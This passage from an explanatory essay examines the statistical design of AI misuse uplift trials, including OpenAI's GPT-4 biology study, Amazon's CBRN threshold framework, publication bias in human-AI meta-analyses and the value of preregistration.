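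Greater expertise did not make analysts more likely to agree with the original study, and studies with large samples were as sensitive to the choice of analysis as small ones. A confidence interval gets narrower as a study recruits more people, but it accounts only for chance differences in who took part and leaves out the uncertainty about what another analyst would have done.

Uplift studies have an advantage here because they are experiments. Reanalyses of experiments reached the original conclusion more often than reanalyses of observational data, by 13 percentage points. Nearly half of the experimental claims held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. Random assignment is a likely reason, because it removes the need to decide which differences between the groups to adjust for, and the red-card teams diverged most visibly on that decision.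 Researchers running uplift studies must still decide which outcome matters, what counts as a pass, and how to treat several outcomes at once.

### OpenAI's biology study

The answer to the last of those questions determined the main finding of an early and influential uplift study. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use only the internet, and the rest to use both the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 received a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students received the standard version.

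Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage from the idea for an attack to the release of an agent. Biosecurity specialists at the company Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The study used five measures for each task: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken, and how difficult the participant found it.

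On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and the gain for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was significant after OpenAI corrected for running many tests, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, it would not have needed the correction and the difference would have been significant.

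The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret. The experts may have gained more because they could judge and use the advice, or because their version of the model answered everything they asked. The students used the standard model, and OpenAI noticed that they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

"At most" is also stronger than the data allow. The footnote does not specify whether total accuracy means the experts' scores or everyone's. If it means the experts', a gain of 0.88 points would need a standard error of about 0.52 or less to be significant in a one-sided test. With a standard error of 0.52, the 95% interval would run from slightly below zero to about 1.9 points. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous, so there is no way to tell whether 1.9 points is mild.

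### Whether to correct for many tests

OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI does not state how many tests it ran, but five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants would make 50. If GPT-4 had no effect and the 50 tests were independent, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 2.5 significant results on average and a 92% chance of at least one. The correction would lower the threshold for each test to 0.001.

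A stricter significance threshold reduces statistical power. With 25 people per arm and a large true effect (d = 0.8), a one-sided test has about 88% power at a threshold of 0.05 and about 40% at 0.001. These are the usual approximations, and the exact figures for groups this small are 87% and 34%. The table gives the approximate power for other thresholds and for a medium effect.

| Threshold for each test | Power for d = 0.5 | Power for d = 0.8 | False positives expected in 50 tests if AI has no effect |
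|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (corrected for 50 tests) | 9% | 40% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 (corrected for 5 tests) | 29% | 69% | 0.5 |
| 0.025 (corrected for 2 tests) | 42% | 81% | 1.25 |
| 0.05 (no correction) | 55% | 88% | 2.5 |
| 0.20 (a deliberately lenient threshold) | 82% | 98% | 10 |

OpenAI would have needed nearly 60 people per arm to get back to 88% power for an effect of d = 0.8 at a significance threshold of 0.001. It had kept the sample small partly for safety, because every participant learns something about biological weapons.

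Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many comparisons without a hypothesis and reports whichever one is significant. He argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the beginning, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and that the natural test of it was the one in the footnote, which was significant. Marcus called the result the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of running many tests to make a weak result look strong, because an unnecessary correction had hidden a real warning.

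OpenAI does not report having named total accuracy as the primary outcome before seeing the data. Accuracy is the most natural choice, since OpenAI listed it first and defined it as whether a participant had included all the key steps, but several other outcomes would have seemed just as obvious afterwards. These include completeness, accuracy and completeness together, and the number of participants who scored at least 8 out of 10. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as a level of increased concern, and the number of participants who reached it did not differ significantly. A reader who chooses total accuracy because of the significant result in the footnote is using the freedom that Simmons and colleagues warned about.

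Two of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker than the main one. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it, and Marcus took this as a possible fourfold effect. Chance alone would put at least four of the five successes in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons. Marcus also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That would be right if different people had done each task, but the same 50 experts did all five, so a group that happened to include abler people would tend to lead on every one. If scores on different tasks correlate at 0.5, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five by chance about one time in six.

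The correction has a similar defect, because nobody can say exactly how many tests to correct for. Simmons and colleagues identified this problem in 2011 when they rejected adjusted thresholds as a general remedy. OpenAI could have corrected for the five tasks, for the 25 combinations of task and measure within each group, or for all 50, and the power to detect a large effect would have fallen from 69% with five tests to 40% with 50. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are closely related, as accuracy and completeness are, because related tests produce fewer separate chances of a false alarm.

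OpenAI would have done better to name total accuracy in advance as the primary outcome for each group. After correcting for two tests, the study would still have had 81% power to detect a large effect, and the other outcomes could have helped explain the result. Marcus recommended a similar approach for a follow-up, with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test. As it stands, the experts' result is moderate evidence of a moderate gain. OpenAI comes close to this reading in its discussion, where it says that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information, but the phrase that reached the headlines was "at most a mild uplift".

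### Which error costs more

The argument about correction stems from a disagreement about what the test is for. OpenAI observed that most statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while in a test of model risk a false negative may do much more harm. It wanted the study to work as a tripwire, so a test that seldom detected a real risk would be of little use.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift researchers should invert the usual priorities of behavioural science, which guards more against false positives than false negatives. They recommend planning for 95% power, using lenient corrections for multiple tests, and running equivalence tests before anyone claims that a model is safe. But with a significance threshold of 0.05, 95% power makes the two error rates equal, at 5% each. At the usual 80% power, the false negative rate is four times the false positive rate, so this is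 a real change but not an inversion. A researcher who was more worried about false negatives would also raise the threshold. In a study with 25 people per arm, raising it from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the power to detect d = 0.5 from 55% to 82%.

How far to relax the significance threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has a one in four chance of giving an uplift of d = 0.5 and otherwise gives none. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold with the least expected harm for 25 people per arm is about 0.07, close to the convention. If a missed danger is ten times as bad, the best threshold is about 0.4. The study would then catch 94% of dangerous models but also raise an alarm about 42% of harmless ones, and a developer might reasonably question whether it was worth running. With 75 people per arm and the same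 weighting, the best threshold falls to about 0.13, and the study catches 97% of dangerous models. So when missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, a lenient threshold is justified, but the case for a larger sample is even stronger.

The case against leniency is that false alarms also do harm. Simmons and colleagues thought false positives were perhaps the most damaging error in science, because they persist in the literature, prompt further work on effects that do not exist, and can lead to ineffective policies and a loss of credibility. In AI safety, a false alarm can lead to months of unnecessary retraining, or to safeguards that block legitimate questions from biologists. After several false alarms, people may ignore the next warning. These harms are probably still much smaller than the harm of missing a danger if the danger is an attack that could kill thousands, but they may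 not be if it is a model that slightly improves phishing emails.

A more troubling objection is that lenient rules encourage flexible analysis. If analysts may skip the correction whenever the stakes seem high, anyone who already believes that a model is dangerous can look for an outcome on some task with a p-value below 0.05, and with 50 tests to choose from, they are almost guaranteed to find one.

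But researchers can also abuse strict rules to hide an effect. The psychologists Simmons and colleagues had in mind wanted significant results because journals published them. A developer about to release a model has a commercial reason to hope for a null result, and a strict correction makes one easy to get. Adding measures that nobody expects to change, such as the time taken, lowers the p-value threshold for the measures that matter. Excluding the heaviest users, recruiting fewer people or replacing a graded score with a pass mark would also hide an effect, and a developer could defend each of these choices. There is no sign that OpenAI did this on purpose, and it published its data and the awkward footnote. Still, readers should check a developer's study carefully for choices that favour a null result.

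An analysis can be lenient without being flexible. A team can announce before the trial that it will run one test of total accuracy and act on any p-value below 0.20, which leaves nothing to decide later. Vaccaro and colleagues also call for preregistration, partly because uplift results can influence decisions about releasing a model. They advise reporting raw p-values beside the corrected ones, which lets readers who disagree about how serious each kind of error is apply their own threshold.

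### Amazon's three conditions

Amazon chose a strict rule for a much larger study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 527 people without expert training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with an unreleased model on a second day. Another group planned without AI and did not return, and a third had the model from the start. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI scored each stage of every plan for qualities such as accuracy and chance of success.

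This design allows a comparison of plans written from scratch with AI and without it, and another of the first group's revised plans and the same people's original ones. Amazon would declare a material uplift in one of the four domains only if at least one metric differed significantly in both comparisons after a Bonferroni correction, and by at least 10% of the metric's range each time.

Only the radiological plans met the rule. In the chemical domain, AI improved the practical side of plans during revision but not the science, and Amazon recorded no material uplift. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Amazon gave its model further training to address the radiological result, updated its content filters, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

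One strength of the rule is its minimum size, which prevents a trivial difference from causing alarm just because the study is large. Another is that it requires agreement, which protects against a flaw in the revision comparison. The people who revised their plans with AI had four more hours to work on them, and no group used those hours without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. A second look cannot explain a gain that also appears in plans written from scratch.

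The same conditions can also cause a study to miss a real danger. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and the two were independent, both would succeed only 64% of the time. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because the comparisons share some of their data. The study would also miss a model that is excellent at repairing flawed plans but no better than a search engine at starting them, even though an attacker would need only one of those kinds of help. Adding a fourth group that revised its plans without AI would have fixed the flaw in the revision comparison, so that its result could count on its own.

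The correction also covers many metrics. The experts gave five scores for each stage of a plan and four for the plan as a whole, so a plan with five graded stages would have 29 scores. The first comparison is between about 45 people who used AI from the start and 90 who planned without it. Correcting for 29 tests raises the smallest effect it can detect with 80% power from about d = 0.5 to about d = 0.7.

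Requiring an observed gain of 10% of the range creates a further difficulty. If the true gain is exactly 10%, about half of all studies will observe less than that, however many people take part. Ten percentage points is also a very large change in the probability of a rare event. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. An increase from 1% to 10% would be tenfold and still fall short of the required gain. Elsewhere in the same study, Amazon treats a 3% chance of mass casualties from a chemical plan as notable, since about 3% of past chemical plots had caused 100 or more casualties. A minimum ratio, or a lower minimum gain for the rarest and worst outcomes, would suit these probabilities better.

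The rules matter because they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same numbers. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a scale from 1 to 10. That gain appears statistically significant if total accuracy is the only thing tested, but not after a correction for every test. It also falls 0.02 points short of Amazon's standard for size, which would be 0.9 points on that scale.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

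Researchers can avoid relying on one analysis by running all the reasonable ones and publishing the results side by side. Methodologists call this a multiverse analysis, or a specification curve when they arrange the estimates in order of size. *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the red-card researchers recommend this approach to scientists who cannot recruit dozens of teams. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* mentions similar, older practices in econometrics and climate science.

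OpenAI's data would suit this well. An analyst could score both accuracy and completeness in three ways: as an average, as the number of answers rated at least 7, and as the number rated at least 8. Doing this for the experts, the students and everyone together would give 18 estimates. If nearly all of them showed a gain of similar size, the argument over the footnote would matter much less. If only average accuracy among the experts stood out, readers would know that the finding depended on that choice.

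However, all 18 estimates come from the same 100 people, so they aren't independent evidence. A lucky draw of participants would push most of them in the same direction. The analyst can allow for this by having a computer randomly relabel who had GPT-4 and repeat all 18 analyses, thousands of times. If only 2% of the relabeled data sets produce at least as many significant results as the real one, the 18 results together have a p-value of 0.02, and the analyst doesn't need a Bonferroni correction or an argument about the number of tests.

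Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* warns that the method treats every included analysis as correct. A developer could hide a worrying result among dozens of insensitive analyses, and a critic could do the reverse, so the list of analyses should be fixed in advance, as a primary outcome is. For a safety decision, the upper ends of the analyses' confidence intervals are more useful than the share of analyses that are significant. If the upper end is below the smallest effect of concern in every reasonable analysis, the developer has good grounds for reassurance. Otherwise, the developer needs either a specific reason to reject the exceptions or a larger study.

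## Results that are never published

A complete set of reasonable analyses still covers only released data. If researchers publish some trials but not others, the published record can mislead even if every team was honest.

In the earlier example, many teams test a true effect of d = 0.3 with 25 people per arm. If only significant results were published, the published average would be about 0.7. Selection is rarely that strict. If teams published 60% of significant results and 20% of the rest, the published average would be about 0.41, which is still more than a third too high. More trials of the same size would not help, because the average would only settle closer to 0.41. This can happen without anyone hiding results, since a researcher with a dull result may move on to a more promising project.

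### A count of unpublished experiments

Those publication rates are close to real ones. Selective publication is usually hard to measure because an abandoned study leaves no trace, but *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) examined experiments from a programme with a complete list. The programme, TESS, runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults for researchers who win a competition. It ran 249 between 2002 and 2012. Franco and colleagues traced what happened to them, emailing the researchers in over 100 cases, and analysed 221. TESS reviewers had approved every design and required adequate statistical power, so poor design or tiny samples are unlikely to explain the null results.

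| | Null results | Mixed results | Strong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 48 | 82 | 91 |
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up but not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Most of the loss of null results happened before any journal editor saw a paper. Researchers published 59% of the null results they wrote up, compared with 64% of the strong results. But they wrote up only 17 null results, so journals could still have had a moderate preference for strong ones.

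The researchers' expectations of journals also mattered. Of 26 who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had given it a lower priority than other work. The remaining two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit, so readers never learned of the null results from the better studies.

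Franco and colleagues relied on the researchers' own descriptions of their results, and some of the latest experiments may have been published after the count. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 40 percentage points. Franco and colleagues expected selective publication to be at least as severe elsewhere, since people who have won a competition for expensive data have more reason than most to publish. Many uplift trials are expensive too, but we can only guess whether the same rates apply to them.

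### How meta-analysts look for missing studies

Without a complete list of the studies that were run, meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, have to look for signs of selection in the published ones. They usually start with a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect size on the horizontal axis against its standard error on the vertical axis, with the largest studies at the top. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. If researchers have shelved small studies with weak results, one of the funnel's bottom corners will be empty.

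Egger's regression test checks for this lopsidedness by measuring whether effects grow as standard errors grow. Trim-and-fill adds an invented mirror image for each study that seems to lack a counterpart, then recalculates the average. PET-PEESE extends the trend to estimate the effect a study with no sampling error would find.

A p-curve uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, p-values below 0.05 are spread evenly, so a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If the effect is real and the studies have 80% power, about three quarters of them do. P-values bunched just under 0.05 therefore suggest selection or flexible analysis.

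Selection models estimate both the true effect and how much less likely a nonsignificant result is to be published than a significant one. In the invented example, a successful model would estimate that nonsignificant results are a third as likely to be published, and would in effect count each published one three times.

All these methods need many studies. If the example also included trials with 200 people per arm, the same selection would raise their average only to about 0.32, because most of them would reach significance anyway. With five trials of each size, comparing this average with the small trials' 0.41 would detect the difference about one time in ten. Detecting it reliably would take about 100 trials of each size. A p-curve drawn from three or four significant results is similarly uninformative.

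They also require the studies to be similar. A team that trains every participant intensively usually has fewer participants and may well produce a larger effect, which would make the funnel lopsided even if no studies were missing. Real differences between studies can also hide a gap left by selective publication.

Each correction for publication bias works well under some conditions and badly under others. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* points out that researchers need to know the conditions to choose the right correction, but can't learn them until they have corrected properly. It proposes robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which averages over many models and gives more weight to those that better predict the observed results. Applied to a large set of psychology meta-analyses, RoBMA indicated that more than half had overestimated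 the size of their effect.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that RoBMA can pull an estimate toward zero twice, through its prior assumptions about the size of a real effect and through the weight it gives to a model with no effect. A corrected estimate near zero therefore doesn't prove that the effect is absent.

### Corrected estimates for human-AI experiments

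Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and found signs of selective publication in one of two comparisons. People working with AI did worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, where g is d with a small correction for sample size), and the funnel plot for this comparison showed no significant asymmetry. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but both asymmetry tests for this comparison indicated selective publication.

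Uplift studies compare people using AI with people alone, so the warning applies to the estimate that matters most for misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals were mainly interested in whether AI helps people, and so selected on that result. They chose not to correct the estimate of 0.64, arguing that many corrections overshoot, so it is unknown how much of it selection explains. The funnel plot is also hard to interpret, because real differences between experiments account for 94% of the variation in this comparison. For example, an experiment with an AI system far better than its users would show a large effect even with few participants.

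The symmetric funnel plot for the other comparison does not rule out selective publication. If researchers tended to publish experiments in which the human-AI team did well, both averages would be too high, and the true figure for this comparison could be lower than −0.23. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, this selection could not have produced the negative result.

Persuasion research shows a weaker sign of publication bias. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments and found AI about as persuasive as people overall, but the experiments covered many kinds of AI, from virtual assistants to robot journalists. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, included only direct comparisons between language models and people. Their seven studies gave 12 estimates,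 which averaged g = 0.02. Egger's test for funnel-plot asymmetry was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies, and Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low.

With only 12 estimates, the disagreement between the two methods suggests that neither can settle the matter. Hölbling and colleagues also had to exclude four other studies because the published reports lacked the necessary figures and the researchers did not supply enough of them. More than a third of the otherwise eligible studies are missing as a result. If those four had averaged g = 0.2 and carried equal weight, the pooled estimate would have risen from 0.02 to about 0.09.

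Correcting for publication bias makes the most difference in research on learning. In 2025 Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' performance (g = 0.867). According to TechSpot, their paper collected more than 500 citations and almost half a million readers. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalysed the studies and found that the benefits shrank greatly after correction and that the evidence for them disappeared. Humanities and Social Sciences Communications retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026 for a different reason. Its *Retraction Note* refers to discrepancies in the meta-analysis that undermined the editor's confidence in it, and adds that Wang and Fan had not responded to letters about the retraction.

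A much larger analysis supports the suspicion that published results are selected. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found a corrected average of 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected one. The true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9, so the average is little help in predicting what a particular tool would do in a particular classroom.

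Narrower analyses found less evidence of publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching that is updated as new studies appear, also used RoBMA and put the probability of publication bias at 27%. Its corrected estimate was 0.50, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72, which shows that the method does not always reduce an estimate to near zero. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no sign of missing studies on learning to program, where the effect was small even before correction.

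| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | None made, no sign of bias |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | None made, signs of bias |
| Hölbling and colleagues | Language models against human persuaders | 0.02 | 0.02 |
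| *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* | Learning with AI | About 0.6 | 0.20 |
| *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* | Learning to program with AI | 0.06 to 0.21, depending on which study is left out | Unchanged |

The dispute over learning is partly about which studies should be analyzed together. AI may help by different amounts in mathematics lessons and programming courses, and applying one correction to all subjects can make such differences look like selective publication. Still, the uncorrected averages show about three times the benefit that the broadest corrected analysis supports.

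### Which results are missing from risk trials

Trials of AI-assisted misuse are too few and too varied for any of these methods. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 table of nine evaluations includes written attack plans, a hacking challenge and questions about weapons, scored on different scales. Four of the nine have no figures for their outcome, and all four are listed as not significant, while both evaluations with a significant result have an uplift ratio. An average of the available ratios would therefore leave out four null results. As a crude illustration, the five evaluations with figures average about 1.6, but if the other four had ratios of 1, the average for all nine would be 1.3.

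The table also lists the sample size as not provided for four evaluations: those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Meta's trial on chemical and biological attacks. The entry for Claude Opus 4 is wrong. The Future of Life Institute cites group sizes of 8 to 10 from that model's system card, so at most three of the four reports omit the number. The only result the table gives for Meta's trial is "not significant", so without a sample size readers cannot tell what the trial ruled out.

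Even counts of published trials differ. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI and Meta had both reported trials in 2024. The institute may have considered only newer models. Anthropic has written of "several controlled trials" of AI help with planning a biological attack, but outsiders have no list of these trials and so can't check whether it has published them all.

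Several pressures affect what gets published, and they don't all favor the same results. Academic researchers and journalists have reason to prefer striking results, and a finding that a chatbot helps novices make a virus is more striking than a finding that it doesn't. A large benefit can also be striking, and Wang and Fan's paper spread widely because it reported one.

A developer's commercial interest in a null result can affect publication as well as analysis. Developers tend to publish their trials in the system cards for released models. If a trial persuaded a company to hold a model back, the trial might never be published, and the published trials would then come disproportionately from models that seemed safe enough to sell. But developers do publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported a significant uplift for Claude Opus 4, and Amazon reported the radiological result that led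 it to retrain its model. A worrying result can also help a company by making its model look powerful and its safety team look careful.

Security concerns can also prevent a trial from being published, and the most dangerous findings are the most likely to be withheld. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, three were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that developers' methods and results are often very opaque, and that fear of spreading dangerous information is probably not the full explanation.

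Nobody can work out the net effect, because that would require knowing how many trials each kind of organisation runs and how strongly it selects which results to publish. Suppose that 10 trials find a large uplift and 10 find none. If researchers ran all 20 and published 60% of the alarming results and 20% of the others, readers would see six alarming trials and two reassuring ones. If developers ran all 20 and had the opposite preference, readers would see two alarming trials and six reassuring ones. If each ran some of the trials, the published balance could fall anywhere in between, and readers could not tell whether it was correct.

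Standard corrections for publication bias could make estimates less accurate if security rules keep the largest effects from being published. Most selection models assume that significant results are easier to publish, so they would lower an average that was already too low.

A register of every trial started would reduce this guesswork by letting readers calculate the lowest and highest possible share of trials with a worrying result. Suppose nine trials have been published and three of them found a worrying uplift. If the register listed only 10 trials, the share would have to be between 30% and 40%. If it listed 20, the share could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. Each entry could consist of the date, the organisation, the model, the general subject and the planned number of participants, so the register would not need to describe any dangerous method.

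American regulators receive the results of drug trials whether or not a journal publishes them, which makes it possible to measure how much goes unpublished. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the regulators' files with the published literature on antidepressants. The regulators had judged 51% of the 74 trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. The companies had published nearly all of their successes, while most of the failures were either never published or presented as successes.

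Vaccaro and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with government AI safety institutes keeping access-controlled registries of evaluation results and combining them across developers. This would work only if organisations had to register each trial before recruiting participants. A developer that could run a small pilot first, and register only the trials whose results it expected to like, would reintroduce the selection at an earlier stage. The institutes could keep the details sealed and publish a yearly count of the trials that exceeded their preset thresholds, alongside the same count for trials made public.

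## Preregistration and registered reports

In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, design and planned tests with a date stamp before they see any data. A register that listed only the date, the model and the planned number of participants would show that a trial existed, but not how its researchers meant to analyse it. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the full plan and accepts the article in principle before the researchers collect the data.

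### A useful plan and a vague one

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new chatbot helps novices write laboratory plans. Graders will score each plan from 0 to 100, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer would add safeguards if the chatbot raised the average by 10 points. The researchers upload their design to a public registry, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. The registry dates and preserves that version. After the trial, the researchers report every planned analysis, explain any departure from the plan, and label any other analyses as exploratory.

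How much this achieves depends on the detail.

| Decision | Useful plan | Vague plan |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Average accuracy score from two graders who do not know which arm a plan came from | "Quality of the plans" |
| Exclusions | Exclude nobody after random assignment; people who never open the chatbot stay in the AI arm, and a missing plan scores 0 | "Low-effort responses" |
| Stopping rule | Stop at 90 people per arm, and do not compare the arms before then | "About 180 participants" |
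| Test | Two one-sided tests at p < 0.05: is the uplift above zero, and is it below 10 points? | "Appropriate statistics" |
| Smallest effect of concern | 10 points; the developer adds safeguards unless the trial rules this out | Not mentioned |

A team with a vague plan could measure quality as accuracy, completeness or the average of the two. It could exclude nobody, people who finished within half an hour, or people who never opened the chatbot. It could stop at 160, 180 or 200 participants, and it could adjust for skill-test scores or not. These choices allow 54 different analyses, all consistent with the plan.

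Naming the smallest effect of concern also forces the team to work out what each result would mean. With 90 people per arm, the standard error is about 3 points. An observed difference above 4.9 points would be significantly greater than zero, and one below 5.1 points would rule out an uplift of 10 points, so every possible result would do at least one of these. With 25 people per arm, any difference between about 0.7 and 9.3 points would do neither, and the team would find this out before recruiting anyone.

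The plan has to cover the chatbot as well as the people. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for experiments on AI systems, and much of it suits uplift trials. Researchers record the exact model version, its settings and its full instructions. These choices can greatly affect the results. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, and the results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other.

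The template also asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, because a team can try several versions of a study and register only the one that worked. For example, a team might pilot five chatbots and then register a trial of the one that helped most. The trial would still measure that chatbot fairly, since it would use new participants, but readers might wrongly take the result as typical of chatbots.

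### The two stages of a registered report

For a registered report, the team submits its plan to a journal before recruiting. Under the *Registered Reports Guidelines*, the submission includes the research question, hypotheses, procedures, planned analysis, a power calculation and any pilot data. In stage 1, reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. A reviewer of the invented trial might point out that graders tend to reward fluent writing, which chatbots produce easily, and suggest scoring against a checklist of essential steps instead. The team can still make that change at this stage, but it couldn't if the reviewer saw only the finished study.

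If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the result, as long as the team follows the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) reports that more than 300 journals have adopted the format, and that once the plan has passed, authors can make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval. In stage 2, the team adds its results, including any exploratory analyses, and reviewers check whether it followed the plan and interpreted the data fairly. They cannot reject the article for finding that the chatbot made no difference.

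| Cause of misleading results | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples | Helps only if writing the plan prompts a power calculation | Reviewers can insist on a larger sample |
| Analytic flexibility | Limits it, if the plan is specific and someone compares it with the article | Limits it, and reviewers make the comparison |
| Publication bias | A public register reveals missing trials but does not get them published | The journal cannot reject a null result, though the team can still abandon the study |

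No journal can guarantee that a developer will publish a trial's results in its own system card regardless of what they show. The developer could publicly commit to releasing the results by a certain date, but it would be free to break that commitment unless a regulator or a contract enforced it.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered in advance, while all of the later ones were registered before publication.

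Preventing researchers from choosing the main outcome after seeing the results could account for most of that drop. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If they had been free to present it as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate of 57%.

But every registered trial was also a recent one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, because researchers compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods. Other explanations remain possible, because ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the agency had become more involved in designing the trials. So Kaplan and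 Irvin did not claim that registration caused the change.

Cancer research provides contrary evidence. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones did, after allowing for sample size, blinding and industry funding. One possible reason is that companies were quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed. The comparison also covered only published trials, so it could not show whether registration helped null results get published.

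*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Without any selection, a rate of 96% would require nearly all the tested hypotheses to be true and the studies to have at least 96% power. A rate of 44% is easier to believe, since it would arise if about half of the hypotheses were true and the studies had 80% power.

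Replications could account for part of the gap. They made up 58% of the registered reports and 3% of the ordinary articles, and people often replicate findings they doubt. But the essay *Preregistration Is No Panacea* quotes a further analysis by Scheel and colleagues in which the gap was still 46 percentage points without the replications. Researchers may also save their riskiest hypotheses for registered reports, where a null result cannot prevent publication. That could explain some of the remaining gap, though probably not all of it.

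Parapsychology had tried the format decades earlier. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, describe a parapsychology journal that from the mid-1970s reviewed some study plans before the data were collected. They compared registered and unregistered studies over 17 years and found circumstantial evidence that the system had reduced questionable practices. Parapsychology is a useful test because, if psychic powers do not exist, every positive result is false, so a difference in success rates between the two groups cannot arise because one tested more true hypotheses.

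Preregistration seems to achieve less when no journal has promised to publish the study whatever its results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 non-preregistered studies on related topics from the same year. The two groups had almost the same share of positive results, but the preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation.

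| Comparison | Registered in advance | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials with a significant benefit (Kaplan and Irvin) | 8% | 57% |
| First hypothesis supported (Scheel and colleagues, registered reports) | 44% | 96% |
| Positive results (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% |
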